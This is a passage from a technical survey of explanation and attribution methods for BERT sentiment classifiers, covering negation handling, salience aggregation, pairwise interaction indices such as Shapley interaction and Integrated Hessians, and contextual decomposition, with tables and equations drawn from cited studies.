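DecompX and Ali and colleagues' relevance rules both treat the attention weights as fixed, so neither gives "not" any credit for drawing attention away from "bad". Both also hold normalisation constant and divide everything else in proportion, so apart from the biases they do nearly the same calculation in opposite directions.

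On SST-2, Modarressi and colleagues masked increasing shares of the highest-scoring tokens and averaged the results. A scoring method does better when masking leads to lower accuracy and a larger fall in the predicted label's probability. ALTI is another method based on vector distances and rollout.

| Method | Accuracy after masking | Average fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 67.1% | 0.307 |
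| Gradient times input | 66.7% | 0.310 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.5% | 0.340 |
| ALTI | 57.7% | 0.416 |
| DecompX | 40.8% | 0.627 |

GlobEnc and gradient times input are almost tied, as their high correlation would suggest. DecompX is far ahead, but part of its lead probably comes from its signed scores. The gradient methods in this comparison use L2 norms, which have no signs, and neither do the scores from GlobEnc and ALTI. These methods therefore also mask words that count *against* the predicted label, which strengthens the prediction. DecompX masks the supporting words first and pushes accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. When Modarressi and colleagues removed the classifier from the calculation, and the signs with it, the results worsened more than when they left out the biases or the feed-forward steps.

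DecompX also did well at finding a few words that preserve the label. When only the 10% of tokens it ranked highest were kept, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points from 92.9%, compared with 7.3 points for the next best vector-based method and 15.6 for the best gradient method. DecompX is the strongest of these repairs on SST-2, although a comparison with signed gradient scores would have been more informative.

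### Learning token scores from human markings

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small neural network, ExpNet, to turn attention into token scores. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the attention from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads. It passes these through one hidden layer of 16 units to produce a probability that the token is important. ExpNet has 417 parameters, and BERT stays unchanged.

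In each training example, the words that justify the label are marked. People marked the hate-speech data, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked the training data for SST-2 and for CoLA, a grammar task. Mihaila trained ExpNet only on the hate-speech and CoLA data to test it on SST-2. The scores below measure overlap with the marked words in the test sentences.

| Method | F1 on SST-2 |
|---|---|
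| ExpNet | 0.398 |
| LIME | 0.347 |
| SHAP | 0.330 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 |
| Random choice | 0.258 |
| Rollout | 0.133 |

The best competing method, which combines attention with its gradients, scored 0.350. The comparison somewhat favours ExpNet, which can highlight any number of words, while the other methods must highlight exactly three. It is also unclear whether people or a language model first marked the test sentences. The main text describes two people marking them independently, but the appendix describes the two people checking a language model's marks.

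A larger problem is that ExpNet learns to predict which words a person or a language model considers a good justification, and no part of its training measures whether BERT's output depends on those words. If a classifier had learned to associate "eastwood" with a label, annotators would leave the name unmarked, and training would penalise ExpNet for highlighting it. This training target can therefore make a heatmap plausible at best, and Mihaila accepts that the scores reflect annotators' reasoning and are not ground truth.

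Half of ExpNet's inputs cannot affect BERT's label. These are the last-layer attention weights from each word to [CLS], which change only the vector at that word, and the classifier never uses that vector. On SST-2, a version of ExpNet with only these weights scored 0.269, barely above random choice. On the hate-speech data, the same version scored 0.503, higher than the full ExpNet's 0.473, so the best match with human markings on that task came from weights that had no effect on the predictions.

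## Sentiment words, negation and context

A heatmap covers a single text, but developers usually also want to know which words a classifier relies on in general. They can average each word's attribution scores over a set of reviews and rank the words by the result. For film reviews, most of the words on such lists signal sentiment, but some have nothing to do with it. An average score describes negators such as "not" poorly, because their effect depends on the words around them.

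### The highest-scoring words in a test set

In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) made such lists for a BERT-base classifier that got 93% of IMDb reviews right. They took 2,500 test reviews that the classifier labelled negative, scored the tokens by the L2 norm of the gradient, and kept the five highest-scoring tokens in each review. They then clustered the reviews into five groups with similar top tokens.

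| Share of reviews | Tokens with the highest average scores |
|---|---|
| 71% | terrible, horrible, boring, recommend, dull |
| 8% | worst, terrible, avoid, bad, horrible |
| 8% | bad, horrible, acting, worst, recommend |
| 6% | awful, worst, avoid, bad, terrible |
| 5% | 10, 4, 3, /, 2 |

Most of these words are negative about a film in almost any context. "Recommend" is usually positive, but it probably comes from phrases such as "would not recommend". Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, list it among the 20 positive words that most often come straight after a negator in negative IMDb reviews. The gradient norm is unsigned, so it can't show whether "recommend" counted for or against the negative label.

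A word's high average attribution score doesn't prove that the classifier depends on it. Ebert and colleagues checked this on a second BERT classifier, which detects toxic comments. When they inserted each of its ten highest-scoring words at a random position in 10,000 harmless comments, the probability of "toxic" rose by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.31 for the ten words with the strongest statistical link to the toxic label. Masking the high-scoring words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the other ten. The attribution scores therefore contained information about the model that word counts alone did not. Ebert and colleagues did not repeat this test on the IMDb lists.

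### How far word counting gets

A model that ignores context can classify the sentiment of most sentences correctly, but BERT is more accurate. Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, trained a small network that scores each word regardless of its neighbours and adds up the scores. With labelled phrases in the training data, it classified 79.6% of SST-2 validation sentences correctly. Yin, Meng and Chang (2020), in *SentiBERT*, report 92.4% for BERT on nearly the same sentences. Since guessing gets about 50%, adding up word scores achieves about 70% of BERT's improvement over guessing.

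Context accounts for only part of the remaining 13 points. BERT also benefits from pre-training, while the small network has no information about words missing from its training reviews.

On IMDb, the word-adding network reached 91.8%, within the 89.0% to 94.6% that different researchers report for BERT. The figures are only roughly comparable because the test sets differ, but they fit what Socher and colleagues observed about long documents.

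Phrase labels in SST help explain why word counting does so well. Yin and colleagues sorted the phrases in the test sentences by how often sentiment changes between a phrase and its parts, using three labels. Sentiment did not change in 71% of the phrases.

The word scores have to come from training, though. Counting positive and negative words from a dictionary would often fail, because Aithal and Tan found that negative reviews generally contain more positive words than negative words. A trained network can compensate by learning negative scores for words that no sentiment dictionary lists, such as "return" in "I will not return".

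### Ratings, genres and names

The last group in the table contains reviews that include a rating, such as "3 out of 10". IMDb labels come from the reviewers' star ratings, so a classifier can use the rating to predict the label without using the rest of the review. At least 12% of IMDb reviews contain such a pattern, spread evenly over positive and negative reviews. Ebert and colleagues found the same shortcut with ratings of 7 to 10 among reviews that BERT labelled positive.

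Of the 2,500 reviews in the sample, 245 contained a rating. The clustering put half of these in one group, and 98% of the reviews in that group had a rating. Most of the other reviews with ratings had at most one digit among their top five tokens, which suggests that BERT doesn't always rely on a rating when there is one. The clusters isolated reviews with ratings poorly when the scores came from integrated gradients, so the choice of attribution method also matters.

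Statistics on single words would miss a classifier's reliance on ratings such as "3 / 10". The token "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so it has little connection with either label unless "/ 10" follows it. The best check on a suspicious heatmap is to change only "3" to "9" and run the classifier again. Ebert and colleagues cite Ross, Marasović and Peters, who used such altered ratings to expose this weakness in BERT-like models.

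Genre words can work the same way. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) reported that sentiment classifiers trained on ordinary IMDb reviews are sensitive to mentions of genre. If horror films get worse reviews than romances in the training data, the word "horror" can lower the margin even in a rave review of a horror film. Names can also shift the margin, as when DistilBERT gave "lee" and "castro" opposite scores.

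The mathematics of training treats cue words and shortcuts alike. For a very wide network with one simple attention layer, Sun and colleagues derive how the score s_e of a word e changes during training:

$$\frac{ds_e}{dt}=\frac{\rho}{m}\sum_{(x,y)}\sigma(-y\,s_x)\;y\;\omega(e,x)$$

The sum runs over the m training texts x, with a label y of 1 for positive and −1 for negative. The factor ω(e, x) is a weighted count of the word in the text, s_x is the model's current output for the text, ρ is a positive constant, and σ converts a number to a value between 0 and 1. Each text that contains the word raises the word's score if the text is positive and lowers it if the text is negative. A text that the model classifies correctly with an output of 4 or −4 has a σ of 0.02, while a text that it misclassifies with an output of the same size has a σ of 0.98, so the misclassified texts mostly determine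 how the score changes. The formula contains no term for a word's meaning, so "horror" and "horrible" both get negative scores if they occur mainly in negative reviews.

### What a word contributes and what it does to other words

"Dreadful" lowers the margin in nearly every sentence, so one number describes it fairly well. Describing "not" takes at least two numbers, one for its own contribution and one for its effect on the word it modifies, but a heatmap merges these into a single score. In the toy function for "not bad", "not" contributes −1 by itself, and its effect on "bad" is 6.

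Human ratings show that the second number also varies. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) reports ratings for 3,207 words and short phrases. People saw four items at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. An item's score is the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative, so it lies between −1 and 1. The ratings were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.98 between rankings from two halves of the answers.

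Sentiment programs have traditionally used one of two simple rules for negation. One reverses the sign of the word's score, and the other moves the score towards the opposite sign by a fixed amount b:

$$s(\text{not }w)=-s(w)\qquad\text{or}\qquad s(\text{not }w)=s(w)-\mathrm{sign}(s(w))\,b$$

Neither rule fits the ratings well. The phrases with "never" show this most clearly, because the three words below have similar scores on their own.

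| Word | Score alone | Score after "never" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.598 | −0.112 | −0.710 |
| good | 0.556 | −0.542 | −1.098 |
| better | 0.486 | 0.666 | +0.180 |

Reversing the score of "good" predicts the score of "never good" almost exactly, but "never easy" is only slightly negative. "Never better" is more positive than "better", because it means things are as good as they have ever been.

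On average, negators lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 and raised those of negative words by 0.791. The effect varied by negator, with "will not be" lowering the scores of positive words by 1.066 and "never" by 0.650. For comparison, people can reliably notice a difference of about 0.07.

An average shift of 0.791 would move the score of "severe" from −0.833 to just below zero. Many negated criticisms are therefore close to neutral. A two-label classifier that labels "not severe" negative may agree with human readers about as well as one that labels it positive.

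### Intensifiers, contrast, hypotheticals, domains and irony

Intensifiers have smaller effects than negators. In "very good", "very" has little sentiment of its own but strengthens "good". In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data, degree adverbs changed the scores of positive words by 0.20 on average, and over a third of the phrases did not differ noticeably from the word alone. The exception was "less", which lowered the scores of positive words by 0.835, nearly as much as a negator, so "less charming" is closer in sentiment to "not charming" than to "fairly charming".

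In a sentence with "but", the second part often decides the overall sentiment. Yin and colleagues use the example "Frenetic but not really funny", which contains both a contrast and a negation. They tested a version of BERT that averages its token vectors, using SST sentences of the form "X but Y" in which X and Y had different sentiments. It classified X, Y and the whole phrase all correctly in only 26.1% of cases. Because all three had to be correct, 64% accuracy on each would give the same result if the errors were independent, but this is still poor for a task with three labels.

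Hypotheticals can turn praise into criticism without a negator. "It would have been a charming film with a better script" contains two positive words but implies that the film isn't charming. In the human ratings, "would have been" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.49, about half as much as a typical negator.

Some words change sentiment with the subject. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller's plot but a complaint about a car's brakes. A BERT classifier fine-tuned on film reviews may misread the complaint as praise, and a heatmap that marks "unpredictable" as positive would correctly show the cause of the error.

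Irony can reverse the sentiment of a sentence without changing its cue words, as in "a triumph, if you enjoy watching the credits". Wordplay can cause the same problem. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019), an LSTM classified "ecks this one off your must-see list" as very positive. The model apparently did not detect the pun on crossing something off a list, which left "must-see" as the only obvious cue word.

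### How often BERT gets negation wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a set of tests that uses short template sentences because accuracy on ordinary reviews is a poor measure of how well a model handles negation. The failure rates below are for classifiers fine-tuned on SST-2.

| Type of sentence | Example in the same form | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
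| Negator just before criticism | The food was not poor. | 13% | 3% |
| Criticism first, negator at the end | I expected it to be awful, but it wasn't. | 85% | 7% |
| Negator separated from praise | I can't say, after a long flight, that it was great. | 74% | 30% |

In the first two rows, CheckList accepts either a positive or a near-neutral prediction, so the model doesn't have to fully reverse the sentiment. BERT usually classifies the sentence correctly when the negator is next to the word it modifies, and usually fails when the two are far apart or in the opposite order. RoBERTa has the same basic architecture and does much better, so the architecture alone can't explain BERT's failures.

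The fine-tuning data also matters. In *A study of BERT's processing of negations to determine sentiment*, Carranza Tejada, Scholtes and Spanakis (2021) used a program to add or remove negators in sentences from SST and Twitter, and assumed that each change reversed the label. They fine-tuned BERT on different mixtures of data and tested it on the altered sentences. Recall is the share of positive or negative sentences that the classifier labelled correctly.

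| Sentences used in fine-tuning | Sentences used in testing | Recall, positive | Recall, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without negators | The same sentences, negated | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| With negators | The same sentences, without negators | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| One version of each, chosen at random | The other version | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Both versions | Both versions | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The first row shows that pre-training on books and Wikipedia doesn't by itself teach a sentiment classifier how to handle "not". Carranza Tejada and colleagues conclude that BERT memorises sentences instead of learning how negation works, but the third row is hard to reconcile with this. A classifier that had only memorised its training sentences would give each test sentence the label of its opposite version and get nearly all of them wrong, but this one labelled most of them correctly. BERT seems able to learn to handle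 negation fairly generally if the training data contain enough of it. The fourth row is weaker evidence, because the paper describes its test sentences as new in one place and as part of the training data in another.

Some of BERT's "errors" are also doubtful because the study assumes that a negator reverses the label. In one test, the program turned a criticism of the director Todd Solondz into a sentence that says he is "not so intent" on his message that he "does not forget" to entertain. The study labels this positive, but few readers would find the sentence clear. BERT labelled it negative, then labelled it positive when "is not" and "does not" were changed to "isn't" and "doesn't", which is inconsistent whatever the right label is.

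Carranza Tejada and colleagues also attribute 66% of BERT's sentiment errors to negation. They don't report how many errors they examined, so it is hard to judge how reliable this figure is.

Sentences with several negators should be harder still, but SST has too few of them to measure this well. Yin and colleagues' test set had 1,825 sentences with no negator, 325 with one and 34 with two or more. They report differences from BERT rather than accuracies. Their model, which adds information about sentence structure to BERT, outperformed BERT by more as the number of negators rose. This suggests that BERT has particular trouble with multiple negation, but 34 sentences are too few to establish it.

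### Is "not" just a mildly negative word?

One explanation for these errors is that classifiers learn "not" as a weak negative cue. Such a classifier would correctly label many phrases like "not good", where the negative score of "not" can outweigh the positive score of "good", but it would mislabel "not bad" because both words have negative scores.

The training data encourage this. In the SST data that Sun and colleagues used, "not" occurs 2,086 times in negative examples and 813 times in positive ones. Under their training formula, negative examples therefore lower the score of "not" more often than positive examples raise it. The ratio is about 2.6 to 1, slightly below the 3 to 1 they required to call a word strongly tied to a label, so "mildly negative" is a fair description. Aithal and Tan found more negators per sentence in negative reviews than in positive ones in every dataset they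 tried. In restaurant and hotel reviews, the negative ones had almost twice as many.

Small attention models do behave as this explanation predicts. Sun and colleagues trained a model with a single attention layer on SST, then put "not" in front of positive and negative adjectives. Positive adjectives became less positive, as they should, but negative adjectives became even more negative. The reason lies in how this model computes its output:

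$$s=\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,s_j$$

Here s_j is the score of word j by itself and α_ij is the attention weight from word i to word j. The weights for each i add up to one, so the output is a sum of weighted averages. If "not" has a score of −1 and "bad" has −3, each average lies between −3 and −1. The output for "not bad" then lies between −6 and −2, so no choice of attention weights can make it positive. With equal weights it is −4, lower than the −3 for "bad" alone.

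A transformer with one layer and one head made the same mistake with negative adjectives. A model that multiplies the vectors of neighbouring words handled them much better. Sun and colleagues also removed the negator from 65 phrases that began with "not", "never" or "hardly", and the attention model's score rose every time.

BERT has 12 layers and extensive pre-training, so it can behave very differently from simpler models. If "not" only added a negative amount to BERT's margin (its positive score minus its negative score), BERT should fail on nearly all sentences like "the food was not poor". In CheckList, it fails on 13% of them, so it must have learned some interaction between negators and negative words.

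Sentence-level results for BERT also suggest something between the two extremes. Aithal and Tan fine-tuned BERT on whole reviews from several sites and then applied it to single sentences. In negative reviews, it labelled 88.6% of sentences with a negator as negative, compared with 73.1% of all sentences. In positive reviews, it labelled only 44.7% of sentences with a negator as negative, so a negator doesn't determine the label by itself. The higher rate for sentences with a negator in negative reviews could come from a negative score for "not", but reviewers also use negators to complain, so a classifier that handled negation perfectly could produce a similar difference.

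Average scores also can't show whether "not" has an effect of its own. Suppose that "not" contributes nothing by itself, lowers the margin by 4 in "not good" and raises it by 6 in "not bad". If three out of four negated phrases are like "not good", its average removal score is −1.5. "Not" would then appear mildly negative even though it acts only on other words. A better test is to add "not" to sentences without a cue word and measure how the margin changes.

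### Influence paths for "not good" and "not bad"

In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied how information moves through BERT from input to output. They treat the model as a network with one node per token in each layer. A more detailed version adds a node for each attention head and one for the residual connection. Information from a word can reach the output along an enormous number of paths through these nodes.

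The influence of a path is the product of the slopes from each node to the next. As in integrated gradients, the calculation averages over points on a straight line, here with [MASK] as the baseline. For a set of paths that all pass through the nodes π₁, π₂ and so on, the influence is

$$I(x,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\prod_{i}\frac{\partial \pi_i(z)}{\partial \pi_{i-1}(z)}$$

where z is a random point on the line. For sentiment, the last node is the logit margin.

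Checking every path would take far too long, so Lu and colleagues search step by step. They start with all the paths from one word to the output, then go through the layers in order, keeping the token node in each layer with the most influence passing through it. Between each pair of chosen nodes, they then pick either one attention head or the residual connection in the same way. For a word that counts against the target, they look for the strongest negative influence instead. The search doesn't guarantee the best path, but for sentiment it beat all 1,000 random alternatives drawn for each word they checked.

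They applied this to 220 short SST-2 sentences with BERT-base and to six grammar tasks with a smaller BERT. Across all seven tasks, the path took the residual connection at 75.4% of the nodes where it could take either that or an attention head. The strongest path from a word therefore mostly stays at that word's own position, which is more evidence against reading attention weights as a map of BERT's decisions. When the path did use a head on the sentiment task, that head had the largest attention weight only about a third of the time.

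The 75.4% is an average over tasks that mostly concern grammar, and there is no separate figure for sentiment. In sentiment classification, paths with one node chosen per layer carried about 7% of the positive influence, compared with 22% to 33% in the grammar tasks. When a head or residual connection was chosen as well, they carried about 1%. Lu and colleagues suggest that sentiment information may spread over more routes, though the larger model may also be part of the reason.

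To test whether the chosen nodes matter, the researchers set all other nodes to zero and ran the model again. Keeping one node per layer for each supporting word gave 97% sentiment accuracy, compared with 52% for random nodes and 92% for the full model. The reduced model probably did better than the full one because the search uses the correct label to choose nodes that support it. When they also selected attention heads and residual connections, accuracy was 86%, and it fell to 48% when all the attention heads replaced the residual connections. The residual connections are clearly necessary, but removing them disrupts BERT so severely that the drop is not surprising.

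The comparison of "not good" and "not bad" uses one example of each, and BERT classified both correctly. In "not good", the main paths from the two words did not meet inside the network, and "not" had much more influence towards the negative label than "good" did. In "not bad", the path from "bad" interacted with "not" in an internal layer. "Bad" had a large influence towards the *positive* label, while "not" counted against it.

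Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT may use "not" as a negative word by default and as a negator only when a negative adjective follows. This fits the results on word frequencies and small transformers, and would explain why BERT handles most simple phrases like "not poor" correctly. But two sentences can't support a general rule, and Lu and colleagues describe such findings as speculation that needs more quantitative analysis. The signs in "not bad" are also what one would expect from a classifier that handles the phrase well, and restoring "not" before "bad" in the toy example gave the same signs.

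BERT probably gives "not" a mildly negative score by default, which a nearby negative word can override. The evidence for the default is mostly indirect. The evidence for the override is better because the CheckList results come from many sentences. Studies that trace negation through the layers by changing BERT's internal values can test both claims more directly.

### What a heatmap of each phrase shows

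Arras and colleagues used relevance propagation on their LSTM to calculate average heatmaps for several kinds of phrase. They used many words of each kind, so "good" below stands for positive words in general. They included only phrases that the LSTM classified as expected. Positive scores support the label in the second column.

| Phrase | Label explained | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| not good | Negative | not 2.5, good −1.4 |
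| very good | Very positive | very 1.1, good 4.5 |
| very bad | Very negative | very 0.8, bad 4.3 |
| not very good | Negative | not 2.7, very −0.3, good −2.0 |

These numbers look sensible because "not" drives the negative label, "good" counts against it, and "very" takes the same sign as the word it strengthens. A BERT heatmap of "not good" may well look similar, but it would not show whether BERT handles negation correctly. Suppose one classifier adds up its words with the margin −4n + 3g − 3b, so that in "not good", "not" scores −4 and "good" scores 3. A second classifier uses the earlier toy function with an interaction, which gives Shapley values of −3 and 1. Both heatmaps show a strongly negative "not" and a positive "good", and both classifiers output "negative". They differ only on other phrases. The first gives "not bad" a margin of −7, while a classifier that had learned the interaction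 in the "not bad" example would give it 2.

The heatmap of "not bad" can mislead in the opposite way. If its signs match those Lu and colleagues found, "bad" appears as praise and "not" as criticism, and a developer could conclude that the classifier has learned the wrong meaning of "bad". With integrated gradients, "bad" could be blank instead, as in the toy example.

Averaging a word's effect across texts can hide it. "Very" raises the margin in "very good" and lowers it in "very bad", so its average over a test set can be close to zero even if it has a clear effect in every sentence.

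A heatmap can be more helpful when the classifier gets a phrase wrong. The LSTM classified "it never fails to engage us" as negative, and the heatmap showed a strong score for "fails" and almost none for "never". Arras and colleagues suspect that "fails" was so strongly negative that it outweighed "never". The heatmap was right about this sentence, but it would have been a poor guide to how the model handles "never" in general, because the same model did take the word into account in "never engages us".

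Running the classifier on parts of a phrase resolves many of these ambiguities. For "not bad", comparing the margins for "not", "bad" and "not bad" shows whether "not" is negative by itself and whether it changes the effect of "bad". Numerical interaction scores start from the same comparison.

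## Scores for pairs of words and phrases

Comparing the margins of "not bad", "not" and "bad" leads directly to a score for the pair. It is the margin with both words, minus the margin with each word alone, plus the margin of the empty text:

$$\delta=f(\text{not bad})-f(\text{not})-f(\text{bad})+f(\text{empty})=2+1+3+0=6$$

This recovers the 6 that multiplies nb in the toy function. The same calculation gives −4 for "not good". If the effects of two words simply add up, the score is zero.

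### What single-word scores lose

A heatmap shows only one score per word, so it cannot show the interaction of 6 between the two words separately. Every single-word method must either leave the interaction out or include it in the words' scores. Removal scores count it twice, Shapley values and integrated gradients split it evenly between the words, and scoring each word alone leaves it out.

None of these choices lets a reader tell that "not" negates "bad". A classifier with the margin 2n treats "not" as praise and ignores "bad", yet it has the same Shapley values for "not bad" as the toy function, 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad", so the two heatmaps are identical.

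A least-squares fit with one number per word predicts 0.5 for both "not" and "not bad", and −1.5 for both "bad" and the empty text. It explains 31% of the variation in the four margins (R² = 0.31). The same kind of fit for "not good" explains 71%. Adding one term for the pair raises both to 100%.

Real classifiers show a similar pattern. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I Trust You More?*, explained an LSTM's output on altered copies of "the film is really not so much bad as bland". A linear LIME fit had an R² of 0.62. Adding a term for "not" and "bad" together raised it to 0.75, and adding another for "not", "bad" and "bland" raised it to 0.92. To find these groups, they trained a small neural network to predict the LSTM's output on the altered copies, then looked for words with strong connections to the same hidden unit. They concede that the groups aren't guaranteed to be correct,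 but they measured the fit on copies held out from training, so the improvement isn't just a result of having more terms.

### The Shapley interaction index and its rivals

In a longer sentence, the pair score depends on which other words are present. "Not" and "bad" may interact differently in "not bad at all" and "not just bad". With T for the set of other words that are present, the pair score becomes

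$$\delta_{ij}f(T)=f(T\cup\{i,j\})-f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T\cup\{j\})+f(T)$$

The Shapley interaction index averages this over all possible sets T. For a text of M tokens, it is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\delta_{ij}f(T)$$

The weight for each set T is the probability that T contains exactly the words before the pair when the text is randomly shuffled with the pair treated as a single unit. The index also equals the Shapley value of one word when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. In the toy function, "bad" has a Shapley value of 3 with "not" and −3 without it, so the difference is again 6.

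Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, argue that negation should appear as an interaction between the negator and the word it modifies, and that a sentiment network without such an interaction needs fixing. They also point out that the scores of the Shapley interaction index don't add up to the output. The Shapley values of the single words already add up to the whole margin, so in "not bad" adding the pair's score gives 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 instead of 2.

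Shapley-Taylor scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the full text and its output with every word removed. When the index scores words and pairs, each word's score is its effect on its own, and the pairs share the rest. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) object in *Faith-Shap* that this gives too much credit to the largest groups scored, which here are the pairs. They instead choose the word and pair scores whose sums best match the classifier's output across all subsets of the text's words, much as KernelSHAP does for single words.

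These two indices agree on "not bad" but differ when three words interact. The last column of the table below is for an invented classifier whose margin is 6 when all three words of "far from bad" are present and 0 otherwise. The table also includes Integrated Hessians, a gradient method explained later.

| Index | not | bad | Pair | Total | Each pair in "far from bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
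| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | −3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | −3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.33 |

The last column has no correct entry because the classifier has no pairwise interaction to find. Tsai and colleagues explain that the four conditions that uniquely determine the Shapley value for words do not determine a unique index for pairs. Each index needs a further condition, and people can reasonably disagree about which condition is the most natural. A pair score is therefore hard to interpret without the name of its index.

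Each attention head already computes a weight for every pair of tokens, but these weights are probably a poor substitute for interaction scores. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found only weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and Shapley interaction values. This was a preliminary check on selected sentences, though the result fits the other evidence on attention weights.

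### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, get pair scores by applying integrated gradients twice. The integrated-gradients score of "bad" is itself a function of the whole input, so the method can be applied to that score to find how much of it is due to "not". For two different inputs i and j, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

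where x′ is the baseline. The second derivative measures how much the slope for one input changes as the other input changes.

In the toy function for "not bad", the second derivative is 6 everywhere and αβ averages ¼ over the two integrals, so the score is 6 × ¼ = 1.5. Two cross terms have this value, one for the effect of "not" on the score of "bad" and one for the reverse. Subtracting a word's cross term from its integrated-gradients score leaves its main effect, which is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for "not" and 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 for "bad". The two main effects and two cross terms add up to the margin of 2.

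Janizek and colleagues describe the main effect as what remains of a word's score after its interactions are subtracted. This can differ from the word's effect on its own. In the toy example, the cross terms contain only 3 of the 6, and the other 3 stays in the main effects, so "not" has a positive main effect even though it lowers the margin by 1 when it appears alone.

For BERT, a pair of words has 768 × 768 cross terms, one for each combination of a number in the first word's embedding and a number in the second's. The pair's score is the sum of these terms. BERT's activation function is smooth, so the second derivatives exist without any adjustment. Networks built with ReLU consist of flat pieces where the second derivatives are zero, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores. They generally needed fewer than 300 points for the integrals,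 and often about 50. The method has the same baseline and path problems as integrated gradients.

Their main text example is the sentence "this movie was not bad". They compared DistilBERT, fine-tuned on SST to 91% accuracy, with a convolutional network trained from scratch to 82%. Convolutional networks are an older design that combines neighbouring words.

| Model | Prediction | Interactions found |
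|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Positive, 98.2% | Positive between "not" and "bad", although "bad" is negative |
| Convolutional network | Negative, 97.6% | Mostly negative, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad" |

The interactions fit the predictions and suggest why the two models disagree. In another sentence, DistilBERT had a large positive interaction between "painfully" and "funny", although "painfully" had a negative score. These sentences illustrate what the method can reveal, but the quantitative tests in *Explaining Explanations* used simulated data with known interactions, so neither the examples nor the tests establish how often the method is right about BERT.

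A positive interaction between two negative words also doesn't have to mean negation. Janizek and colleagues found that several negative adjectives describing the same film interact positively, because each further insult adds less. In the "awful, awful" example, one copy is enough for a margin of −3, so the pair score is −3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 3, which has the same sign as the score for "not bad". The two cases differ in their margins, which are −3 for "awful, awful" and 2 for "not bad".

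### Contextual decomposition

People read phrases as well as pairs, so another line of work scores a phrase of any length. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs. It splits every vector in the network into a part β that comes only from the phrase and a part γ that involves anything else. Where the network multiplies two numbers, only the product of the two β parts counts for the phrase. If the numbers are 2 + 1 and 3 + 1, with the β part first in each, their product is 12, of which the phrase gets 6. At a nonlinear function such as tanh, the phrase's share is its average effect with and without the rest:

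$$\beta'=\tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(\beta+\gamma)-\tanh(\gamma)\bigr]+\tfrac12\tanh(\beta)$$

This is a Shapley value for two players. The full method treats bias terms separately. After the model processes the last word, multiplying the β part by the classifier's final matrix gives the phrase's score.

To measure negation, Murdoch and colleagues took the score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" and subtracted the scores of the negator and of the part it negates. They did this for SST phrases of fewer than ten words, using the dataset's labels to separate negated criticism from negated praise. The interactions for the two groups were clearly separate, mostly at the extremes of the range for all short phrases. When interactions were computed by leaving words out, the two groups overlapped considerably around zero. The separation found with the first method is good evidence that the LSTM had learned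 some form of negation, and that the sign of the interaction usually matches the direction in which the negator moves the sentiment.

The scores for "used to be my favorite" are harder to judge. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Leaving a word out measures its effect in this sentence, and "favorite" may well make "used to be my" more negative, though Murdoch and colleagues count the neutral and negative scores against the other methods. Contextual decomposition is the better choice for a reader who wants to know what the phrase contributes by itself.

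Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that it doesn't quite do this either, because the rest of the sentence leaks into the phrase's score. In the original method, this happens at the nonlinear functions. With β = 1, the formula above gives the phrase 0.76 if γ is 0, but only 0.40 if γ is 2. A later version, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), changes that step but divides each layer's bias in proportion to the sizes of the two parts, so the other words affect the score through the bias instead. Both versions can therefore give the same phrase different scores in different sentences, which makes it unsafe to subtract the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase.

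### Sampling and occlusion

The alternative that Jin and colleagues propose is occlusion averaged over many contexts. To score "bad" in "this movie was not bad", sampling and occlusion (SOC) works as follows:

1. Remove the words around "bad", up to a set number N.
2. Have a language model, trained on the same reviews, fill the gap with words that fit "bad" and whatever is left of the sentence.
3. Run the classifier on the new sentence, then again with padding tokens in place of "bad", and record the difference.
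4. Repeat this for K different fillings and average the differences.

With c_k for the k-th filling, the score of a phrase p is

$$\phi(p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(c_k\text{ with }p)-s(c_k\text{ with }p\text{ blanked})\bigr]$$

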